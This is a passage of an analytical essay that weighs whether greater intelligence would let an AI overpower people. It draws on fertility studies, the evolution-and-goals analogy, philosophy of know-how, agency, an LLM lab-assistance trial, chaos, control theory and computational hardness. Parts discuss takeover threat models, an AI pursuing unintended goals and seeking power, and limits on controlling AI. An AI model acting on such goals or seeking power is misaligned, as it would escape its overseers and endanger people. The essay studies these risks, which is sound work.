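| Men in samples with an average age of 45 or more | −0.03 (could be zero) |

The review belongs to a literature whose writers call this pattern "dysgenic" and fear that it will lower the intelligence of whole nations, a worry that goes back to the early eugenicists. According to the review itself, the original studies described their tests too poorly for a full meta-analysis.

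Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with staying longer in education also had slightly fewer children. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of a very large number of these variants. Each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Women had 2.84 children on average, so the difference for them is about 3%. The score is also a poor measure of intelligence. It accounts for less than 4% of the variation in Icelanders' schooling, and among the 1,577 people who had taken an IQ test, one standard deviation in the score was associated with a difference of 3.8 IQ points.

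In Sweden, by contrast, more intelligent men tend to have more children. In *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, Kolk and Barclay (2019) linked the birth register to the scores of 779,146 men on a cognitive test that the army gave to nearly every young man before military service. They sorted the men into nine bands by score. Men in the lowest band had 1.41 children on average, while those in the bands above the median had between 1.87 and 1.89. Kolk and Barclay also compared full brothers, who share their parents and much of their upbringing. Among brothers, men in the highest band had the most children, 0.09 more than those in the middle band, while men in the lowest band had 0.56 fewer than those in the middle band.

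Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found much the same among 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. If every child had inherited their father's score, the average would have risen by about half an IQ point in one generation.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how old people are when researchers count their children. Swedish men in the top band who became fathers had their first child at 31 on average, and those in the lowest band at 27.6. Among Swedish men in their twenties, the lowest scorers have twice as many children as the highest, but by the age of 45 the highest scorers have more. Many of the older studies counted too early, including an American study of 317,755 people, by far the largest in the review by Reeve and colleagues.

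Sex matters too, but the Scandinavian registers have intelligence scores only for men because the army did not test women. Estonian records cover both sexes, although they contain education rather than intelligence. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) followed people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout, on average 0.4 more than women with higher education and nearly one more among those born in 1959. Among men born since the 1950s, those with only primary education had the fewest children. The register misses some fathers whom mothers did not name, and if those fathers were mostly poorly educated, the result for men is exaggerated. Even so, education is unlikely to indicate a greater capacity to succeed in men and a lesser one in women, as it would if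 the number of children measured that capacity.

Whether a study includes childless people can also affect its result. In both Scandinavian countries, the lowest-scoring men have a low average number of children mainly because many of them have none. About 20% of the Swedish men were childless, and the rate in the lowest band was roughly double that in the middle band. Low scorers who have several children are more likely than other such fathers to have another. A study of fathers alone would therefore miss the main reason for the positive relation. According to Kolk and Barclay, surveys and school samples have a similar weakness because they tend to miss people with very low scores.

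The relation has probably also changed over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* reports that selection over the long term raised the genetic predictor of years of schooling, the reverse of what happened in Iceland in the last century. It cautions that preliterate societies had no schooling, so it is unclear which trait selection was acting on. For more recent times, Kolk and Barclay tentatively suggest that high status went with more children before industrialisation, and that the relation reversed for much of the twentieth century because high-status families were the first to adopt the ideal of a small family. Now that the ideal has spread to everyone, they suggest, money and status again help people have more children.

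Even a complete count of children only approximates reproductive fitness, because the timing of births also affects how fast a family line grows or shrinks. Suppose two groups each shrink by 10% per generation, the first with generations of 25 years and the second with generations of 33 years. After a century, the first group has shrunk four times, to about 66% of its original size, and the second three times, to about 73%. If both groups were growing by the same percentage per generation, the first would grow more. Sweden's fertility is below replacement, so Kolk and Barclay expect late parenthood to increase the high scorers' share of later generations.

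### Inability, trade-offs and different goals

Where more intelligent people do have fewer children, they may be unable to have more, may be giving up children for education and work, or may not want them. Only in the first case would they have failed, despite their intelligence, to get something they were trying to get. A person who forgoes a third child for a surgical career, for example, has given up one thing she wanted for another.

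Physical inability seems unlikely to be the main cause. *More intelligent people hit puberty earlier but tend to reproduce later* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which more intelligent people showed signs of better reproductive health but started families later and had fewer children. Waiting can, however, leave people physically unable to have the children they want. If a woman puts off her first child until she is 39 and then cannot have the second she hoped for, both the trade-off and her biology contributed.

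The timing of births in the Icelandic data suggests a trade-off between children and education, but time spent in school can't be the whole explanation. The whole difference in family size comes from early births. When Kong and colleagues excluded children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger, the polygenic score no longer predicted how many children people had. High scorers had fewer children in their twenties than other people did, but made up for it after 30. Yet among 11,055 women who had all left school at the compulsory minimum, each standard deviation increase in the score went with 0.079 fewer children.

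Kong and colleagues suspect that the score partly captures a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* fits this suggestion. People whose genes predict more delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, have lower genetic scores for education and higher ones for number of births. The paper's authors warn against treating the size of these associations as a measure of shared biology, and genetic scores are at best indirect evidence of people's preferences.

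Researchers could get better evidence by asking 20-year-olds how many children they want, testing their cognitive ability, and returning when they are 45. If the more intelligent people had always wanted small families and had them, different goals would be the natural explanation. If they had wanted three children and had one, researchers would need to know what stopped them. A reform that made childcare free in some districts a few years before others would help them find out. If a trade-off had been holding people back, they should have more children in the districts that went first. If the cause was infertility or a settled preference for small families, there should be little change. Norway expanded parental leave and subsidised childcare over the period that Bratsberg and Rogeberg cover, and the relation between men's scores and their family size barely changed. This is little evidence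 about women, who usually give up more to raise children, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg stress that their study can't identify causes.

In Sweden, the lowest-scoring men have the smallest families. Kolk and Barclay suggest that these men either want few children or cannot have the families they want, for example because of poor health, lack of money or difficulty finding a partner. They also point out that people in rich countries say they want more children than they have, and that successful men are better able to reach the two or three that most people prefer. If this is right, cognitive ability helps Swedish men have the number of children they want. The registers do not record how many children the men wanted, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

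### What selection favours and what people want

Natural selection is the process by which traits that lead to more descendants become more common. It has no aims that a person could fail to meet. Few people have ever wanted to have as many descendants as possible. Natural selection instead left people with a desire for sex, a liking for status and a tenderness towards infants, because people who had these feelings in the past tended to leave more descendants.

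For most of history, anyone who acted on the desire for sex was likely to have children, so the difference between what people want and what selection favours hardly showed. Contraception made it obvious. Researchers worked out how ovulation is controlled and found a pill that stops it, and hundreds of millions of people have used it to have sex without having children. Here intelligence served what people wanted rather than what selection favoured. A couple who want two children and have two have succeeded, even though selection favours a couple who have five.

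The argument from family size therefore convincingly distinguishes intelligence from reproductive fitness, but it does not show that intelligent people are bad at achieving their own aims. To show that, a critic would have to look at things people try hard to get, such as income or leadership positions.

The critic might answer that people's aims matter little in the long run, because future populations will be made up mostly of the descendants of those who had the most children, but the Icelandic figures suggest that this would take centuries to have a large effect on intelligence. Kong and colleagues estimate that selection on the variants they measured lowers average IQ by 0.038 points per decade, or by 0.30 points for all the variants that affect education, assuming the unmeasured ones behave in the same way. By comparison, measured IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade over part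 of the twentieth century, presumably because of changes in how people lived. A decline of 0.30 points per decade would add up over centuries, but it has no bearing on whether a more intelligent rival could overpower a less intelligent one this century.

### From evolution to machines

Some people who worry about AI see a warning in this same gap between what evolution selected for and what people want. In *Will artificial general intelligence end human life?*, the physician Vinay Prasad summarizes an argument he had heard on several podcasts, that evolution selected humans only for reproducing and that intelligence arose because it helped them hunt and survive. Evolution never selected anyone for wanting to go to the moon, the argument goes, but people wanted to go and did. So developers who select a computer program for doing well at certain cognitive tasks cannot know what else it might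 come to want.

The gap between the criterion and the goal exists across the whole species, so this argument does not depend on whether clever people have more or fewer children than others. All nine bands of Swedish men averaged fewer than two children, far below what men trying to maximise their offspring could have.

Prasad finds the argument interesting but doubts it. Evolution tested people on more than hunting, over millions of years, in a rich environment that was itself evolving. He doubts that a few years of selection by computer can produce an equally broad intelligence. He also thinks that grand ambitions may be by-products of imperfect selection. Intelligence can work against the person who has it, as when a fanatic dies for an idea or a priest gives up having children for one. In his view, such goals survive selection without being favored by it, and a machine that developers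 had selected differently might never acquire them. Many human quests are also attempts to leave a legacy, which may not matter to a machine that does not die. He imagines a machine a million times more intelligent than people that concludes everything is futile and destroys itself.

The doubt about breadth concerns how capable AI will become, and does not affect the point about goals. Prasad's remarks about ambition are better. They show that the human case gives no reason to expect a machine to want what people want, and anyone who imagines an AI with a conqueror's pride is guessing. But the argument he criticises is that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, which does not depend on an AI having such pride. His fanatics and priests are further examples of this. Prasad does not discuss the possibility that a machine with strange goals might still seek power as a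 means to them.

He also does not mention a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Developers can examine a system, notice an unwanted goal and train the system again, whereas nobody was supervising evolution. This advantage depends on the unwanted goal showing up in time. In humans, a desire for sex and a desire for descendants would have looked nearly the same to an observer until reliable contraception became available.

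Prasad is too quick to conclude that the risk cannot be estimated, that nobody knows what a regulator should look for, and that there is, as doctors say, "nothing to do". Not knowing a system's goals is a reason to try to find out what they are before giving it more to do.

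## Knowing how to solve a problem and solving it

Critics of the power premise also say that a solution does nothing until somebody carries it out. Suppose a woman sailing alone has a torn mainsail, and she has read and understood a manual that correctly and fully explains how to mend it. She may still be too frightened to work on deck, or have no thread on board. Her stitches may pull out because she has never used a sailmaker's needle. She may rip the cloth after thirty good stitches, or leave a gap in the seam without noticing and lose the sail in the next squall.

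Someone who has read a manual on mending sails may still fail to mend one because she lacks the will to act, the skill, the means, a steady hand at one particular stitch, or the attention to catch a mistake while she can still repair it. Reading the manual again would not help with any of these. Lack of skill is the contentious case, because someone who has never sewn arguably does not know how to mend a sail, whatever she has read.

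### One kind of knowledge or two

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. Kremer, in *Ryle’s “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context*, writes that Ryle was arguing against the view that a practical activity counts as intelligent only because the person is thinking about propositions, such as rules for doing it.

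Ryle's best-known objection is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out in several versions. Suppose that a person must consider the right rule before she can do anything intelligently. People can consider rules well or badly, since a clever person picks the rule that fits the situation. To do that well, she must first consider a rule about considering rules, and so on, so she would never act. Ryle also argued that no list of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", he wrote, and inculcating them is gradual.

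Critics of the AI-risk inference want to separate thinking from acting on the world. Ryle's distinction does not quite do this, because it separates facts from skills, and he counted reasoning among the skills. In one of his examples, a student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too, and still does not see that the conclusion follows. He lacks the ability to draw an inference, which Ryle counts as knowing how. On this view, thinking itself involves know-how, and a machine that reasons well has a good deal of it.

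Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject Ryle's distinction. In their view, knowing how to swim is knowing a fact about some way of swimming, namely that it is a way for one to swim. They answer the regress by denying that people must contemplate a fact before they act on it. Somebody leaving a room can turn the knob and push the door without forming any thought about doors. They also argue against the view that know-how is simply ability, using the example of a pianist who has lost both arms in an accident. She still knows how to play, they say, but is unable to.

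In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) replied that a pianist who loses her arms is like one who loses her piano. A pianist whose instrument is in storage cannot play tonight, but she has lost only something she needs to use her ability, not the ability itself. Noë adds that the claim that she keeps her ability without arms becomes less plausible as the years pass, because the brain reorganises itself after an amputation and may lose what her playing depended on. He would not change his mind if she could still teach or judge piano playing, since a person can know how people play the piano without knowing how to play it. *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012) also defends the view that know-how is ability, by distinguishing two kinds of ability.

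Stanley and Williamson's account has more trouble with a simpler case. A learner watches a swimmer while an instructor tells him, truly, that this is a way he could swim too. He believes her, so he knows the fact, but he would drown if he fell into the pool. Defenders usually answer that he knows the fact by sight and not in a "practical" way. Opponents object that "practical" knowledge is just skill under another name, and this objection seems fair. One attempt to make the idea precise compares practical knowledge to a computer program that breaks a task into operations the learner can already perform. But anyone who knows a task that way already has the ability to do it.

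Both sides of this dispute give the critics some support. On Stanley and Williamson's view, a person's know-how can be complete after her ability has gone, which is very close to what the critics say. Ryle's view implies that a system that has absorbed every fact about a craft may still not know how to practise it. Noë would add that a system could have the ability and lack what it needs to use it. On all these accounts, the armless pianist can't give a recital. She could teach a pupil to give one, but none of the accounts predicts how well that would work. AI systems act through people and equipment, so how well they can do this matters more than what to call their knowledge.

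### What it takes to be able

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket still has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a racket and a ball. The same distinction applies to machines. When developers report that a system can do something, they usually mean that it did so in a test where somebody else supplied the equipment, access and permission. That is good evidence of a general ability, but whether the system could prevail over anyone depends on its specific abilities, which are limited by its actual situation and the resources it has there.

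Philosophers have often tried to define ability with a single conditional: S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. David Hume gave a similar account of liberty in 1748. The analysis fits most everyday cases, but there are counterexamples in which the condition is not necessary for having the ability, and others in which it is not sufficient.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. In the example, he has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. His arm works and the bowl is within reach, so he would succeed if he tried to take one, which means that under the analysis he has the ability. But he cannot bring himself to try, so he is unable to take one. The opposite problem arises when a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so under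 the analysis she lacked the ability, although she sinks such putts nearly every time.

Defenders of the analysis can say that the golfer lacked only the specific ability at that moment, but this doesn't answer Lehrer's case. Other philosophers replace the conditional with a disposition, like the fragility that a glass keeps even when packaging prevents it from breaking. Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that this version has some of the same problems. Jaster herself proposes that a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to.

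Lehrer's example supports the critics because it shows that knowledge, a working body and a bowl within reach are not enough if nothing leads the person to try. The missed putt supports them less directly. On Jaster's account, ability depends on how often somebody succeeds, and a success rate that is excellent for one putt may be poor for a task made up of fifty.

### Agency

An AI model that writes a perfect plan when asked and then stops has not tried to carry it out. Agency, meaning the selection and execution of actions in pursuit of a goal, is therefore a separate requirement from cognitive ability. Peter Hankins made this distinction in 2016 in *It's not Intelligence*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities about a talk by the writer Sam Harris. Harris had argued that AI will keep improving until it overtakes people. Hankins asked what it would be better at, and divided "intelligence"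 into computation, inventiveness and agency.

Computation is moving numbers around according to rules. Hankins grants that machines keep getting faster at it but doubts that results improve in proportion, since people who have used spreadsheets for twenty years still wait for them. Inventiveness depends on circumstances as well as talent. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but nobody in his day had the metallurgy to make strong boilers. Agency requires desires, plans and intentions, and in 2016 Hankins thought AI was "still at zero" on these. He also denies that a machine could ever have more agency than people, because something either is an agent or is not.

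His main argument is that the three capacities can exist separately. A machine with agency would not automatically be fast or inventive. And if machines without agency can be fast and inventive, people can use them too, so rebellious AI systems would have no natural advantage.

This argument works only if agency is hard to add. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, not of the model. The same model can answer single prompts, or it can plan, act and respond to the results once the surrounding software gives it tools, memory and a chance to continue. Developers now build such systems routinely, so engineers can combine intelligence and agency even if the two are separate capacities. People may have equally good tools, but they need time to read and understand the output before acting on it, and a machine acting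 for itself would save that time. Hankins may be right that nobody can be a million times more responsible for their actions. But agency in the plainer sense of pursuing a goal through a series of actions does come in degrees, since one system may lose track of its goal after ten steps and another after a thousand.

A reader objected in a comment on the post that a machine needs only to imitate agency to be a threat. Hankins replied that ants and bees have incredibly sophisticated imitations of intentional behaviour, yet an ants' nest would not fare well against a human city, even if the two were the same size. The reader's argument is stronger. Ants would do badly because they cannot make new plans when the city does something unfamiliar, and calling a machine's behaviour an imitation does not show whether the machine has the same weakness.

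Agency is only one of the things that Sienicki and Sienicki place between good thinking and large effects. They write effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination with other systems and people, and η (eta) for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They give F no particular form, and they say that not every factor has to be present and that increasing one need not increase risk. The expression is therefore a checklist and predicts nothing by itself. But only one of its six entries is cognitive ability, which makes it a fair summary of what the bare power premise leaves out.

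They also point out that a model without any tools can have large effects if people act on what it writes. A doctor who follows a model's mistaken recommendation may harm a patient even though the model had no goal. Such accidents matter for safety, but they fall outside the power premise, which is about machines achieving their goals.

### Fifty steps

Small risks of failure add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, and a single failure ruins the plan. The chance that the whole plan works is then pⁿ. With fifty steps and 95% reliability at each step, that chance is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. For an even chance of success, each step would need to be 98.6% reliable.

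Now suppose the worker notices a failure with probability q and then gets one more attempt. A step succeeds if the first attempt works, or if the first fails, the worker notices, and the second works. The probability of that is p + (1 − p) × q × p.

| Failures noticed and retried once | Success at each step | Success over fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 7.7% |
| Half | 97.4% | 26% |
| Nine in ten | 99.3% | 70% |
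| All | 99.75% | 88% |

Critics can point to the 7.7%, because it shows that a worker may know what to do at every step, and be good at each one, yet rarely finish. But people who worry about AI can point to the 88%, because noticing that something has gone wrong and working out why are partly cognitive. A system that catches all its mistakes would finish more than eleven times as often as one that makes mistakes at the same rate but catches none.

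Correcting errors takes more than cognition, however. The worker must be able to observe the result and must have spare materials and time, and some steps cannot be sped up. If ten of the fifty steps allow only one attempt, the best figure falls from 88% to 54%. Opponents can also prevent a second attempt, for example by installing a burglar alarm. The calculation also assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. If the worker failed because of a false belief, she will probably fail the same way again until she discovers the mistake.

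### Tacit knowledge and a laboratory trial

Experienced workers catch many errors from signs they would struggle to describe. A baker can feel that a dough needs more water, though she might not be able to write instructions a beginner could follow. This is called tacit knowledge, and people acquire it mostly through practice or by watching others. Laboratory biologists rely on it to work deftly with their hands, keep samples free of contamination and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. An AI system that has learned from text may lack the knowledge that biologists never wrote down.

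Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such a system can help a person do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. All the participants had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instruction in laboratory technique. Each worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

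The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did. Yet leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of developing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group would complete the sequence.

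AI may still have helped, despite the difference of only one person. In a post hoc analysis of all five tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value under their statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than double the chance of success. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

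Part of the shortfall came from a lack of correct knowledge rather than a lack of manual skill. In the cloning task, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones about as often. Beginners may also lack the background to recognise a bad answer. A lack of tacit knowledge probably explains some of the rest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration teaches bench skills better than text does. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI help came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

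More than half of the internet group taught themselves the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because biologists traditionally learn its skills from a mentor. This suggests that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than they had thought. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed. The estimate for the AI group was similar but could be due to chance. This was an exploratory analysis of one task, so it is only weak evidence that cognitive ability helps with this kind of practical work.

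So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A complete project would be harder than the figures suggest, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, the tasks did not have to fit together into one project, and the cloning was easier than in real work. But the figures may also understate what people could do with AI, because the models date from mid-2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and nobody had automated laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, although the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

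The trial's main limit as evidence about the power premise is that it tested whether AI models could teach beginners. If an AI system directed trained technicians instead, they could spot many of its mistakes and would already have the skills that are hard to teach through text.

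## What thinking cannot predict, control or speed up

Even a system that had skilled technicians and carried out its plans without mistakes would face limits. Some processes magnify small errors until forecasting becomes impossible. A controller cannot correct what it cannot detect, some problems take too long on any known computer, and cells take time to divide however intelligent the system is. Critics of the power premise appeal to all of these limits. The limits are real, but each has a formula, and the formula usually supports a narrower conclusion than the critics draw.

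### Forecasting chaotic systems

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by a small amount ε (epsilon), then after a time t the forecast is off by roughly

ε × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) is a number that describes how fast errors grow in that system. The error grows 2.7-fold in every characteristic time, which is 1/λ. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some size Δ (delta), it stays useful for a time

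T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement bring small gains in foresight. Measuring ten times more accurately adds 2.3 characteristic times, measuring a million times more accurately adds only 13.8, and measuring a trillion times more accurately adds 27.6.

How much further ahead better measurement lets us predict depends on the system. Errors in predicting the orbits of the inner planets grow about 2.7-fold every five million years, so measurements a million times more precise would add about 69 million years of foresight, far more than anyone needs. In a weather system whose errors double every two days, the same improvement would add about 40 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors about individual clouds and storms grow much faster.

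More computing power does not solve the problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei says that even an incredibly powerful AI could in general predict the motion of three bodies attracting one another by gravity only marginally further ahead than people and computers can now. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and expects a great deal from AI, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate this limit. He suspects that economies are also a bit like chaotic systems, but the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has suggested to him that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

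But an agent can sometimes get the result it wants without a forecast. A child can balance a broomstick on her palm, although the slightest tilt would grow exponentially if she held her hand still. She keeps watching the stick and moving her hand, so her errors stay small. Sensitivity can even help someone who can steer, because small pushes have large effects. The Earth, the Moon and a spacecraft form a three-body system of the kind Amodei describes, and in the early 1980s NASA engineers used small engine burns and five passes by the Moon to redirect a spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet it was not designed to visit.

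Another way to deal with chaos is to choose a more predictable route. A farmer who cannot forecast next August's rain can dig a well, and a casino owner who cannot predict one spin of the roulette wheel can predict the year's takings fairly accurately. But steering and rerouting are not always possible. An admiral whose fleet has to sail six weeks before a landing cannot adjust to the weather on the day, and an AI in his position could forecast hardly any further ahead. Chaos therefore removes most of a better mind's advantage in long-range forecasting, but much less of its advantage where it can observe and correct.

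### How much a controller has to know

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), published his law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose a system can face D different disturbances, its controller has R different responses, and under any one response each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Then the controller cannot keep the number of possible outcomes below D/R.

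A caretaker with three heating settings for twelve kinds of weather must use at least one setting for four or more kinds, which produce at least four different indoor temperatures. Cleverness can help him find the best assignment but cannot reduce the number of temperatures below four. A fourth setting would let him reduce it to three. However, the law assumes that different kinds of weather produce different indoor temperatures under the same setting. Thick walls make many kinds of weather feel the same indoors without a caretaker doing anything.

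The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a related bound in 2000, which deals with what the controller knows. It measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin that nobody has looked at carries one bit. The bound is

ΔH ≤ ΔH(open) + I

- ΔH is the amount of uncertainty about the system's state that the controller removes by acting on what its sensor shows.
- ΔH(open) is the most that it could remove by acting without looking.
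- I is the information, in bits, that the sensor gives about the state.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup and a robot has to get it heads up. The robot can either turn the coin over or leave it alone. If it can't look, neither action reduces the uncertainty about the coin, so ΔH(open) is zero. A one-bit sensor that always reports heads or tails correctly lets the robot turn the coin only when it shows tails, which removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is right only 90% of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits of information. The robot can then get heads at most 90% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

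If the coin is replaced with a dial that has four equally likely positions, there are two bits of uncertainty, but the sensor still gives only one bit, which shows whether the pointer is in the top or bottom half. The robot can always bring the pointer into the top half, but it has only an even chance of getting the position it wants there. A child following a two-line instruction would do as well as a great physicist with the same single reading.

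She might, however, think of turning the dial by one position and looking again. If the pointer was at one of the two top positions, it will now either still be in the top half or have moved to the bottom half, so the second reading shows exactly where it is. Although thinking cannot extract more information from a reading than it contains, it can help her choose more informative readings to take.

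The bound restricts fine control much more than it restricts damage, so it doesn't protect anyone from crude force. If the robot could pick up the coin and put it down heads up, it would not need a sensor, because ΔH(open) would already be one bit. Similarly, an army can cut off a town's water without knowing which house each defender is in. Ashby's law also applies to people who want to control an AI system, since they need enough different responses to deal with the different things it might do.

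### Problems that stay hard

Adams, who wants to replace talk of intelligence with talk of hardness, complains that discussions of superhuman AI usually grant the machine godlike powers of computation and then argue over whether it could affect the physical world. He thinks they grant it too much computational power. Computer scientists class some problems, in their standard forms, as NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed answer is easy to check but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. Examples include finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry, and determining whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a formula makes the whole formula true.

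The number of different round trips through n cities is (n − 1)!/2, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, and twenty allow about 60 quadrillion. Some methods are faster than trying every trip, but the time they need in the worst case still grows exponentially. As with chaos, a much faster computer helps only a little. If a method takes about 2ⁿ steps, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

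Adams grants that nobody has proved efficient methods for these problems impossible, though he says all serious students of the question believe they are. That belief seems reasonable, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion about AI, because the theory concerns exact answers in the worst case, and an agent in the world can usually make do with less. A method from 1976 always finds a round trip at most 50% longer than the shortest, if a direct road is never longer than a detour, and in practice other methods come much closer. In 2006 researchers even found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest possible. A courier company whose routes are 3% too long will do well against a competitor whose routes are 10% too long.

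Perfect chess provably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, yet programs that play imperfectly on the ordinary board beat every human. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post on the limits of machine intelligence, likewise argues that a dangerous AI need not be optimal, only better than human defences. Those defences are also limited by computational hardness.

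Adams makes a stronger argument when he suggests building barriers around AI out of hard problems, as designers of ciphers do. An attacker cannot break a good cipher just by being cleverer, but he may still steal the key or find a mistake in the software around the cipher. Some common ciphers also depend on problems, such as factoring large numbers, that nobody has shown to be NP-hard (at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem).

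In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued that an intelligence explosion is implausible. Such an explosion would begin when an AI slightly better than people at designing AI built a better one, which built a better one in turn. Chollet's first objection is that general intelligence does not exist, because another theorem, known as "no free lunch", shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign".

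Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked through a simple case in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Someone watching a possibly biased coin sees M heads and N tails, and estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. If every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would be useless, as the theorem implies, because past tosses would not help predict the next one. In a world with biased coins, the rule works for any bias, which makes it more general than a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73%. A human is more general still, because she would also notice a coin that alternates between heads and tails. This answer seems decisive, because the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any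 pattern, and ours has patterns.

### Experiments that take calendar time

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues that much of science consists of waiting for results. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he attacks a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out within hours how to design artificial proteins, emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later receives by courier proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced ones. Kelly calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve such problems by itself "thinkism". He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. That takes experiments on living cells, whose metabolism cannot be sped up to suit the experimenter. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new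 about particles without a collider.

One way to try to avoid slow experiments is to simulate the cell. Kelly argues in a later essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body, and scientists would still have to test it against bodies. He is right, but the omissions are often harmless. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses while treating the Moon as a smooth ball. Kelly also accepts that simplified models help researchers choose the most promising experiments, that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and that he could be wrong. The remaining dispute is over how many slow experiments a very good thinker would still need.

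Chollet also argues that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He thinks our surroundings already limit us more than our brains do, and that science shows the same pattern. Physics, he says, made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although far more people were working on it. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview excerpt from AI Podcast Clips, he accepts that any problem-solving process can be sped up, and denies only that this leads to an explosion.

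Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply that clever agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not run out of wheat in the year 1200 and stop growing. He broadly accepts the point about recent physics but blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hinder a single unified machine. He also objects to what he calls the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy, arguing that a supernova is not infinitely hot but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone is not enough. He thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because better tools help to make better tools, and that a larger and faster population of average minds would speed it up further.

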